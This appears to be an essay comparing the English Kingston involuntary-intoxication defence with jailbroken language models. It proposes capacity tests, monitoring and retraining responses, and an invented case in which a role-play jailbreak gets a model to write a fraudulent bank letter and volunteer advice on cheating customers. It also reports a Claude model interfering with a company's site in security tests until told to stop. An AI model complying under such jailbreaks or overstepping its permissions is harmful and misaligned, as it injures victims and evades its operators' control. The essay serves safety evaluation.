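Supporters of an excuse can point to duress, but that defence has a condition that works against Kingston. Besides asking whether the defendant gave in to the threat, the court asks whether a sober person of reasonable firmness might have done the same. For a spiked drink, the equivalent question would be whether an ordinary person given the same drug might have done what Kingston did. Most people would not, because they lack the desire that the drug released in him. A supporter could reply that the fair comparison is with someone who has the desire and normally controls it. That is reasonable,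 but it would treat Kingston more generously than the law treats a person under threat.

Crosby (2010) divides theories of criminal blame into those based on choice and those based on character. According to Crosby, a choice theorist would convict Kingston even though outside factors had made it extremely difficult for him to choose to obey the law, and only a character theorist could excuse him, because he had acted out of character. The theories are closer than this suggests, because a choice theorist can require more than a choice. H. L. A. Hart, for example, thought that punishment was fair only if the person also had the capacity and a fair opportunity to choose otherwise, and a strong enough drug could take both away. Character is also an uncertain basis for acquitting Kingston, since his desire was as lasting a part of him as his restraint.

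Part of the disagreement is over whether an excuse has to be complete. *Pleading Involuntary Lack of Capacity* argues that English law is badly equipped for the many ways people lose capacity through no fault of their own, some of which should excuse them fully and others partly. It discusses *R v T* (1990), in which a woman took part in a robbery a few days after a man raped her. A partial excuse would suit loss of self-control, which comes in degrees. English law has one for murder, where diminished responsibility reduces the crime to manslaughter. There was no lesser crime to which indecent assault could be reduced, so Parliament would have had to create one.

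A lighter sentence can partly serve the same purpose. Andrew Ashworth, quoted in the Irish consultation paper, argued that drink should generally leave a sentence unchanged, because the offender's weakened self-control counts in his favour while society's disapproval of misusing intoxicants counts against him. If someone else spiked his drink, only the first consideration applies, so a judge has good reason to reduce the sentence a great deal.

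Lord Mustill's worry about invented stories is a weaker objection. Courts already have to test claims of spiking, even in places where spiking is no excuse. CNA's *Doctor and friend convicted of taking ecstasy at Sentosa villa party* (2026) reports that a judge in Singapore rejected two men's claims that someone had spiked their drinks, because they had not behaved like unsuspecting victims. They were on trial for taking the drug, so the issue was whether they had taken it knowingly, not whether they had lost control. Judging by behaviour is also risky, since a drug can make its victim look as if he is enjoying himself. Still, the case shows that claiming to have been spiked is not enough to secure an acquittal.

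A capacity test with the burden of proof on the defendant seems the best of these rules for people. It excuses a person because he had no fair chance to hold back, which is why an excuse seemed attractive in the first place, and it does not excuse someone whom a drug merely made bolder. It would help very few defendants, and Kingston might not be one of them.

### What a court would need to know about a model

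The same rules require quite different evidence when the agent is a language model.

| Rule | What matters | Kingston, if his account was true | What a court would need to know about a jailbroken model |
|---|---|---|---|
| England since *Kingston* | Intent | Guilty | Did its internal activity represent the answer it was about to write, and guide the writing? |
| Scotland | Intent, unless the drug destroyed reason | Guilty | The same, and did it still understand the request? |
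| Queensland, section 28 | Capacity to understand, to hold back or to know right from wrong | Probably guilty | Could any reason still have made it refuse? |
| Model Penal Code, section 2.08(4) | Substantial capacity to appreciate that the act is criminal or to obey the law | Arguable | How strong a reason would it have taken? |
| Commonwealth Code, section 8.5 | Cause | Possibly not guilty | Would it have refused the same request without the jailbreak? |
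| An excuse based on character | Usual conduct | Disputed | How does it behave across many ordinary conversations? |

Researchers can test for functional intent and for cause, but it is harder to test whether a model had the capacity to refuse. Suppose a model gets the same jailbreak 100 times and refuses 30 times. Those refusals may be no more than chance in how the model picks its words, like sixes in a series of die throws, so they don't show that it had the power to refuse the other 70 times.

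A better test would keep the jailbreak and add a reason to refuse. Some American lawyers have asked whether a defendant who pleads an irresistible impulse would have done the same with a policeman at his elbow. If not, he could control himself when given a strong enough reason. A researcher could add a line to the jailbreak saying that the operator forbids this kind of answer, or that the user has threatened a particular person. If the model then refuses, it could still respond to reasons, and it complied earlier because the reasons it had were too weak. If nothing makes it refuse, it is closer to having lost that capacity. Any extra text might disrupt a fragile jailbreak, so the researcher would also need to check that the jailbreak still works with an irrelevant line of the same length in place of the reason.

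Something similar happened in Anthropic's security tests, although nobody had jailbroken the models. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped interfering with a real company's site when the operator explicitly told it to stop. Because the model could hold back, its failure to do so without being told is a reason to judge it more severely under a capacity test.

Usual conduct is hard to measure, even for a popular model with millions of conversations, because someone must decide which of them count. If a widely shared jailbreak nearly always works, complying with it is also part of the model's usual conduct. Good behaviour in ordinary chat may also reveal little about how the model would act in unfamiliar situations, just as a clean record reveals little about a defendant who was never tempted.

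By analogy with the duress standard, researchers could also try the same jailbreak on other models with similar safety training, though none of the rules in the table requires this. If almost all of them comply, the attack was strong and this model was no weaker than the rest, but if only this model complies, the fault is more plausibly its own.

### Why the causal rule excuses almost every jailbreak

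If a model would have given the same harmful answer without the jailbreak, the jailbreak made no difference, so showing that a jailbreak worked usually also shows that it caused the answer. The other condition in section 8.5 is nearly as easy to meet, because a model does not choose the messages it receives. If a court read "jailbreak" for "intoxication" in that section, it would have to excuse almost every jailbroken model. The exceptions would be models that often answered the request without the jailbreak too, and perhaps models whose own replies contributed to the jailbreak over a long conversation.

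The causal condition excludes many more cases for people than for models. Most people whose drinks are spiked commit no crime, and some of those who do would have committed it sober, so a defendant who shows that the drug caused his act tells the court something it could not have assumed. A user trying to jailbreak a model tries different wordings and keeps the ones that work, so he has already selected the successful prompts for causing the model to comply.

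This counts mainly against the comparison. Section 8.5 does not excuse everyone whose conduct had an outside cause. A clerk who hands over confidential files for a bribe would not have done so without the money, but the bribe doesn't excuse him, because it worked by giving him a reason. His case falls outside the rule because the rule covers only intoxication, which the Irish commissioners, adopting the Model Penal Code's definition, defined as "a disturbance of mental or physical capacities" that results from substances in the body. The term "jailbreak" has no such limit, and some jailbreaks work by giving the model reasons.

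The comparison works much better if it is limited to alterations such as steering, which disturb a model without giving it a reason to act. Excusing a model altered in this way seems right for the same reason as excusing a badly drugged man. A deceived model's excuse would instead have to be that it was mistaken about the facts.

But part of the problem does lie in the rule, because a causal test treats a slight push and an overwhelming one alike, even with real drugs. Suppose a spiked drink makes a man a little bolder, and he steals a phone he had almost decided to take. If he would have left it there sober, the drug caused the theft, and the wording of section 8.5 gives him as good a defence as someone the drug had made helpless. Jailbreaks also vary in strength. One polite sentence may be enough to get an answer from a model that was already close to giving one, while another model answers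 only after a long and elaborate attack. The causal rule excuses both, but under a capacity test only the second model would have much of a defence.

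## Deciding what follows for the model and its user, with a worked case

Lord Mustill refused Kingston a defence partly because a judge could allow for the drug when passing sentence. Nobody sentences a model, but after a harmful answer its developer still has to decide whether to change anything.

### What takes the place of a sentence

English judges sentence most adults with five purposes in mind: punishing the offender, reducing crime, reforming the offender, protecting the public and making the offender repair the harm. Punishment and repair have no obvious meaning for a model, which has no liberty or money to lose, but a developer still has reason to pursue the other three. It can retrain the model, which resembles reform, or monitor the model's conversations, much as a probation officer supervises an offender. It can also narrow the model's deployment, for instance by removing its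 ability to send emails, as a court takes away a dangerous driver's licence. The developer may also choose to change nothing.

Mitigation works differently for a model, though. A man whose drink was spiked deserves a lighter sentence, and he probably needs little supervision because it is unlikely to happen to him again. But a jailbreak that works once can spread online within hours, and thousands of people can then use it on the same model. So if an outside influence easily overcame a model's restraint, that is a reason to do more about the model, even though it would be a reason for leniency if the same thing happened to a man.

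The right response depends on what the tests found.

| Finding | Response it supports | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harm recognition stayed high but the refusal signal fell | Retraining that links the two, and monitoring of harm recognition | The model had the information, but it did not lead to a refusal |
| Harm recognition was missing | Screening of finished answers, and training on disguised requests | A monitor that relied on harm recognition would miss these requests |
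| The model misunderstood its situation or its permissions | Clearer instructions and technical barriers | Correct information may be enough to change what it does |
| The model volunteered harm in unrelated tasks | Narrower deployment, or withdrawal, until the developer finds the cause | Blocking one jailbreak could leave the tendency in place |
| The harmful answer was minor, and repeated tests rarely reproduce it | No change | A change could do more harm than the fault |

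The retraining in *HARC* made most of the attacks it measured much less successful, which is some evidence for the first response. Monitoring is also feasible, but most of the requests that even a good monitor flags can be harmless. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful. A monitor flags 75% of those, about the rate Zhao and colleagues achieved against persuasion attacks, and 1% of the harmless requests. It flags 75 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones, so about one flag in fourteen is correct. The developer would do better to check flagged requests more closely instead of blocking them all.

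Retraining is a riskier answer to volunteered harm. It may remove the tendency, as it seemed to do in OpenAI's experiments, or it may only teach the model to behave well in situations that resemble the training. The developer would need to test the retrained model on tasks quite unlike its training tasks.

### One conversation and the whole model

One harmful reply shows that the model can produce such replies, but not how often it does. If a model accepts 2% of harmful requests, 10,000 such requests will produce about 200 harmful answers without any jailbreak. Users who publish one of these answers usually leave out the refusals that came before it.

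Persistence makes this worse. Suppose a user tries 200 versions of a prompt, each with an independent 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The successful conversation may look like proof of a serious weakness, although the model refused almost every time. (The weakness is still real if users can try 200 times for free, but the developer could reduce it by limiting repeated attempts.)

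For the same reasons, one refusal does not show that a model is safe. A useful claim about the whole model has to specify which requests, jailbreaks and version the researchers tested. The version matters because a developer may have replaced the model before anyone investigates the complaint, whereas a defendant is still the same person at sentencing.

Retraining a model also affects many more people than sentencing a defendant does, because it changes the replies that every user gets, including a nurse with a legitimate question about overdoses. A single conversation can justify an investigation, or an urgent temporary restriction if the model has given someone working instructions for a nerve agent, but a permanent change to the model needs repeated tests.

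### The person who spikes the drink

English law can punish someone for administering a drug even if the victim commits no crime afterwards. Under section 23 of the *Offences against the Person Act 1861*, a person who unlawfully and maliciously gives someone a poison or other "noxious thing", and so endangers life or causes grievous bodily harm, faces up to ten years in prison. Section 24 sets a maximum of five years for giving someone such a thing with intent to "injure, aggrieve, or annoy" them.

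Whether something is noxious can depend on the dose. In *R v Marcus* (1981), a case about sedative tablets in a neighbour's milk, the Court of Appeal held that a jury should consider the quantity as well as the substance. If Penn put a sedative in Kingston's coffee to get material for blackmail, section 24 would fit well, since Penn must at least have meant to aggrieve him.

Section 61 of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 creates another offence, which covers drugging for a sexual purpose. Mountford Chambers, a group of barristers, explains that the offender must intentionally give the victim a substance without consent, intending to overpower them for sexual activity. The maximum sentence is again ten years.

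Parliament has passed a new spiking offence, but it does not yet appear to be in force. Section 134 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law in April 2026, will repeal section 23 of the 1861 Act and replace section 24. The new offence will be administering a harmful substance, "including by spiking", with intent to injure, aggrieve or annoy, and will carry a maximum sentence of ten years. Section 134 needs regulations to bring it into force, and the official text of the Act still marks it as prospective. On 9 November 2026 Powell reported in *MOJ circular* that several other offences in the Act had come into force, but did not list spiking. Prosecutors therefore still seem to have only the older offences.

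The Ministry of Justice's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), a factsheet from before the Act passed, describes the new spiking offence as a modern one that will also cover attacks such as pepper-spraying someone. The offence may be easier to understand, but it will not make spiking much easier to prove, because it will still require proof of who administered the substance and what they intended. Queen Mary University of London points out that the existing offences are sufficient in theory, and that cases fail because drug tests come too late or cameras do not show who did what.

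### Using an innocent agent

If the drugged person commits a crime, the person who drugged him may also be guilty of it. Courts treat someone who acts through an innocent agent as though he had done the act himself. An innocent agent is someone who carries out the act but is not guilty of the offence, for example because he lacks the required mental element or is too young.

In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum and said it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby didn't need it and left it on a mantelpiece, where a five-year-old child found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, even though neither the nurse nor the child knew what was in the bottle.

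Under the Lords' ruling, Kingston was not an innocent agent, because he had the intent. A person who drugs someone to get him to commit a crime can be his accomplice, and then both are guilty. If the drug leaves the victim too confused to know what he is doing, only the person who planned the crime is guilty, and the courts treat the planner as the main offender.

A court hardly needs this rule for a model, because a model is not a person in law and so is closer to a crossbow than to the nurse. A user who gets a model to write and send fraudulent emails has sent them himself, whether or not the model recognised the fraud. Whether the model was disinhibited or deceived matters for repairing it, but gives the user no defence.

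### The user who jailbreaks a model

The spiking offences cover giving a substance to a person, so they do not apply to a user who jailbreaks a model by sending it a message. English law has no specific offence of jailbreaking either. The user's liability normally depends on what he asks for and what he means to do with it.

Someone who gets a model to write letters from a fake bank may commit an offence under the Fraud Act 2006 before sending any. The Act covers making or possessing articles for use in fraud, and these can be electronic data. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 also covers making or obtaining a program to use for hacking. A person who publishes a jailbreak could be guilty of assisting crime under the Serious Crime Act 2007 if he means it to help offenders or believes it will.

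A novelist or a safety researcher can send the same prompt without committing any of these offences, because neither plans a crime. The exception is material that is itself illegal to make or possess, such as indecent images of children.

It is less clear whether a jailbreak could itself be unauthorised access to a computer. The company lets the user send messages to the model, but its terms may forbid using them to defeat the safeguards. A prosecutor could argue that the user knew he had no permission for that kind of access. The defence could answer that he used the program in the ordinary way and only broke a contract.

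The prosecution has a stronger case when someone plants instructions. Suppose a man hides a message in a web page so that a woman's AI assistant will read it and send him her private files. He has used the assistant to access data she never allowed him to see, and he is also the closest equivalent of the person who spikes a drink.

### When the developer is responsible

A developer whose model helps a criminal usually did not want the crime to happen. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to American criminal law, explains that someone who helps an offender is generally guilty only if they meant the crime to succeed. It compares two companies. Backpage, a classified advertising website, edited prostitution advertisements and coached advertisers on getting past its moderators. Two of its officers pleaded guilty and a court convicted three others. FedEx allegedly kept delivering drugs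 for illegal online pharmacies after officials warned it, but it gave the pharmacies the same service as its other customers. Prosecutors dropped that case four days into the trial.

A company that offers a general-purpose model, knowing that some people will jailbreak it, looks more like FedEx than Backpage, unless its staff help fraudsters word their prompts.

A developer could also be guilty of recklessness without intending a crime, but that is hard to prove too. Just Security describes the prosecution of Ford over a fatal fire in a Pinto, a car whose fuel tank had a design flaw. Prosecutors argued that executives knew about the danger and ignored it to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors charged the backup driver, who had been watching a video, but not the company. A developer would be at greater risk if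 it had received repeated, specific warnings about a dangerous jailbreak and done nothing.

In the United Kingdom, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made companies easier to convict. Since 29 June 2026, an organisation has been guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within his actual or apparent authority. This rarely makes a company liable for a jailbreak, since a manager does not commit fraud merely because a stranger used the company's model to commit it.

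Another section of the Act, which may matter more, lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act 2023 to AI services, including by requiring providers to reduce illegal AI-generated content and the use of their services for certain serious offences. By 31 December 2026 ministers must either put draft regulations before Parliament or report on their progress. Such duties would suit the usual case better than the criminal law does, because a developer whose model is easy to jailbreak has normally taken too little care but has not joined in the user's crime.

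### Building agents that refuse illegal acts

The threat of prosecution does little to stop a user who is anonymous, abroad or legally immune. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that the law should also impose duties directly on AI agents, by which they mean systems that can do computer-based work as well as a human expert. Developers would have to build these agents to refuse illegal acts. An agent would be loyal to the person it worked for, but only within the law.

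O'Keefe and colleagues call agents without this limit "AI henchmen", and are especially worried about governments using them. A human official may refuse an unlawful order, but a government staffed mostly by henchmen would have few people left to refuse. Legal immunity can also protect the state and its officials from being held to account afterwards. For this reason, they present their proposal as an addition to developer and user liability.

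Models can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts, so O'Keefe and colleagues think programmers no longer need to translate a few laws into computer code, as earlier writers often imagined they would. A future agent could look up the relevant law, check whether it has changed and consult a lawyer in hard cases.

Knowing the law would not be enough, however. Jailbroken models can comply with a request while their harm recognition stays high, and an agent could similarly recognize that an act is illegal and still do it. A dishonest employer would have a reason to look for a jailbreak, since it would make his law-following agent willing to break the law for him. The proposal therefore depends on training that makes refusals withstand jailbreaks by the person giving the orders.

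It also depends on facts that an agent may not have. A locksmith and a burglar can ask the same question about a lock, and helping the burglar is criminal only because of what he plans to do. An agent that refused whenever a crime was possible would be useless to the locksmith. The idea works better for acts that the agent can tell are illegal from the facts it has, such as entering a computer system after its owner has refused permission.

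### An invented case: the bank letter

This case and all its figures are invented. A company offers an AI assistant for office work. A user tells it to play Max, a consultant who never turns a client away, and asks for a letter that will trick pensioners into revealing their bank details. The assistant writes a convincing letter, and the user posts it to forty people.

The company's testers send the model 500 harmful requests. It normally accepts 10 of them (2%), but it accepts 300 (60%) when the Max message comes first. The average harm score is 7.8 without the message and 7.6 with it, compared with 2.8 for harmless requests, so harm recognition has hardly changed. But the refusal signal has fallen to the level seen for requests the model normally accepts.

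The testers then use the Max message with 600 neutral tasks, such as planning a holiday or tidying a spreadsheet. The model produces no unprompted harmful suggestions, but the true rate may still be above zero. If it were *p* per task, the chance of seeing none in 600 independent tasks would be (1 − *p*)⁶⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/600. The 95% upper bound is therefore about 0.5%, or about 5,000 harmful suggestions in a million similar tasks.

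The questions a court would ask of a drugged defendant then have these answers:

1. **How did the altered state come about?** The user brought it about, and the record of the conversation proves it. The model had no part in choosing the message, although the message works partly through its meaning.
2. **Was there intent?** High harm recognition is not enough, so the testers weaken the activity that represents the letter as a fraud while the model is writing. It now writes an ordinary bank letter. The model functionally intended to write a fraudulent letter, but nothing shows that it wanted pensioners to lose money.
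3. **What does this show about its ordinary behaviour?** The model normally refuses 98% of such requests, so the jailbreak overcame a restraint that usually works.
4. **Did the jailbreak release an aim?** There is no sign of one under this jailbreak, and any tendency to volunteer harm in tasks like these is probably below 0.5%.
5. **Could the model still hold back?** The testers add a line saying that the operator forbids fraud, and acceptance falls from 60% to 12%. An irrelevant line of the same length leaves it at 59%. The model could still respond to a reason to refuse.
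6. **What follows?** The company should retrain the model so that harm recognition leads to refusal even when it plays a character, and monitor for similar prompts in the meantime. The user is guilty of fraud, as he would be if he had written the letter himself.

Suppose a court made the same findings about a man whose drink someone had spiked. In England he would be guilty, because he had the intent. He would be guilty in Scotland too, since he had not lost his reason, and in Queensland, since he could still control himself. He would probably have no defence under the Model Penal Code either, because a simple reminder was usually enough to stop him.

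Australia's federal code could clear him if the drug caused what he did. If a jailbreak counts as intoxication, the testers' figures support the same defence for the model. Of every 60 requests it accepts under the jailbreak, it would have accepted about 2 anyway, so the jailbreak accounts for at least 58, or 97%. An excuse based on character would probably succeed too, because the model rarely accepts such requests without the jailbreak.

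### The same case without harm recognition

Now suppose the user disguises the request as a programming exercise. The model again accepts 60% of requests and volunteers harm in none of the 600 neutral tasks, but the average harm score is 2.9, almost the same as for harmless requests. Telling the model that the operator forbids fraud has no effect, but it refuses almost every time when told that the exercise will produce a fraudulent letter.

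This model could refuse, but it had not recognised that there was anything to refuse. A man in the same position could say that he did not know he was writing a fraudulent letter. Fraud requires dishonesty, so under all six rules he would have an answer to the charge whether or not a drug excused him. The user would still be guilty, like the mother in *Michael*.

Before the testers accept that answer, they should measure harm recognition with a direction computed from disguised requests, and keep measuring while the model writes. If recognition returns and the model finishes the letter anyway, they should treat what it wrote after that point as they would the first version of the case.

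The company's response should change too, to a separate check on finished letters and training on disguised requests.

### The same case with volunteered harm

In the last version, as in the first, harm recognition is high and the refusal signal has collapsed. But the model gives unrequested advice on cheating customers in 72 of the 600 neutral tasks, or 12%. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between about 10% and 15%. Without a jailbreak, the model gives no such advice in another 600 tasks.

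Nobody asked for this advice, but it could come from the Max character, so the testers try five very different jailbreaks. One names a pirate, another a saint, and a third is a meaningless string.

Suppose the pirate proposes robberies, the saint proposes nothing harmful, and only Max suggests cheating customers. The harm then depends on the character, so the jailbreak seems to have created the aim. The company should make it harder to get the model to play such characters, and can reasonably keep using it for work where users can't give it a character.

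Suppose instead that the model suggests cheating customers in 10% to 14% of tasks under all five jailbreaks, including the saint and the meaningless string. That makes it much more likely that the model already had the tendency. The company should stop giving the model access to customers' accounts, look for the source of the tendency in the model's training, and check whether the tendency also appears in unusual situations without a jailbreak.

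This difference affects the legal results for the volunteered advice less than one might expect. The table is based on the assumptions that the model recognised the advice as harmful, its internal activity guided the advice, and a reminder from the operator usually stopped it.

| Rule | A man in this position, if the drug created the aim | A man in this position, if he already had the aim |
|---|---|---|
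| England | Guilty | Guilty |
| Scotland | Guilty | Guilty |
| Queensland | Guilty | Guilty |
| Model Penal Code | Probably guilty | Probably guilty |
| Commonwealth Code | Not guilty | Possibly not guilty, if he would have held back without the drug |
| Excuse based on character | Probably excused | Disputed, because the aim was part of his character |

Where the aim came from matters much more to the company than it does under most of these rules, because it determines what the company has to fix.

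### Mistakes in judging the case

The bank letter doesn't show that the model wanted to cheat pensioners, because the user chose the victims and the crime. The skill of the letter shows only that the model can write well, and the rise from 2% to 60% is in how often it does what users ask. The neutral tasks are better evidence of an aim, and in the first version of the case the model did nothing harmful in them.

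The judge might also ask the model why it wrote the letter. If he asks in the same conversation, it may continue to play Max and say that it has always enjoyed cheating people. If he shows it the letter in a new conversation, it can only interpret the text as an outsider would. An innocent explanation deserves no more trust than a confession, as Anthropic learned from its security incidents. The judge could ask the question 100 times to see whether the answers agree, but they could agree and still be wrong.

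Relying on a single jailbreak is an easier mistake to overlook, because 600 tasks sound like a thorough test. They give a good estimate of how the model behaves as Max, but Max is only one jailbreak. Suppose the model would volunteer harm under one jailbreak in five. A tester who picked one at random would have an 80% chance of missing the problem, however many tasks he ran with it. With ten jailbreaks picked independently, the chance of missing it would fall to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

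By the same calculation that gave the 0.5% bound, the testers would have to try about 60 jailbreaks and find no harm under any of them to be 95% confident that fewer than one jailbreak in twenty makes the model volunteer harm. They would also need to run enough tasks under each jailbreak to detect harm. Sixty rewordings of the Max message would not be enough, because they would probably all fail or succeed together.
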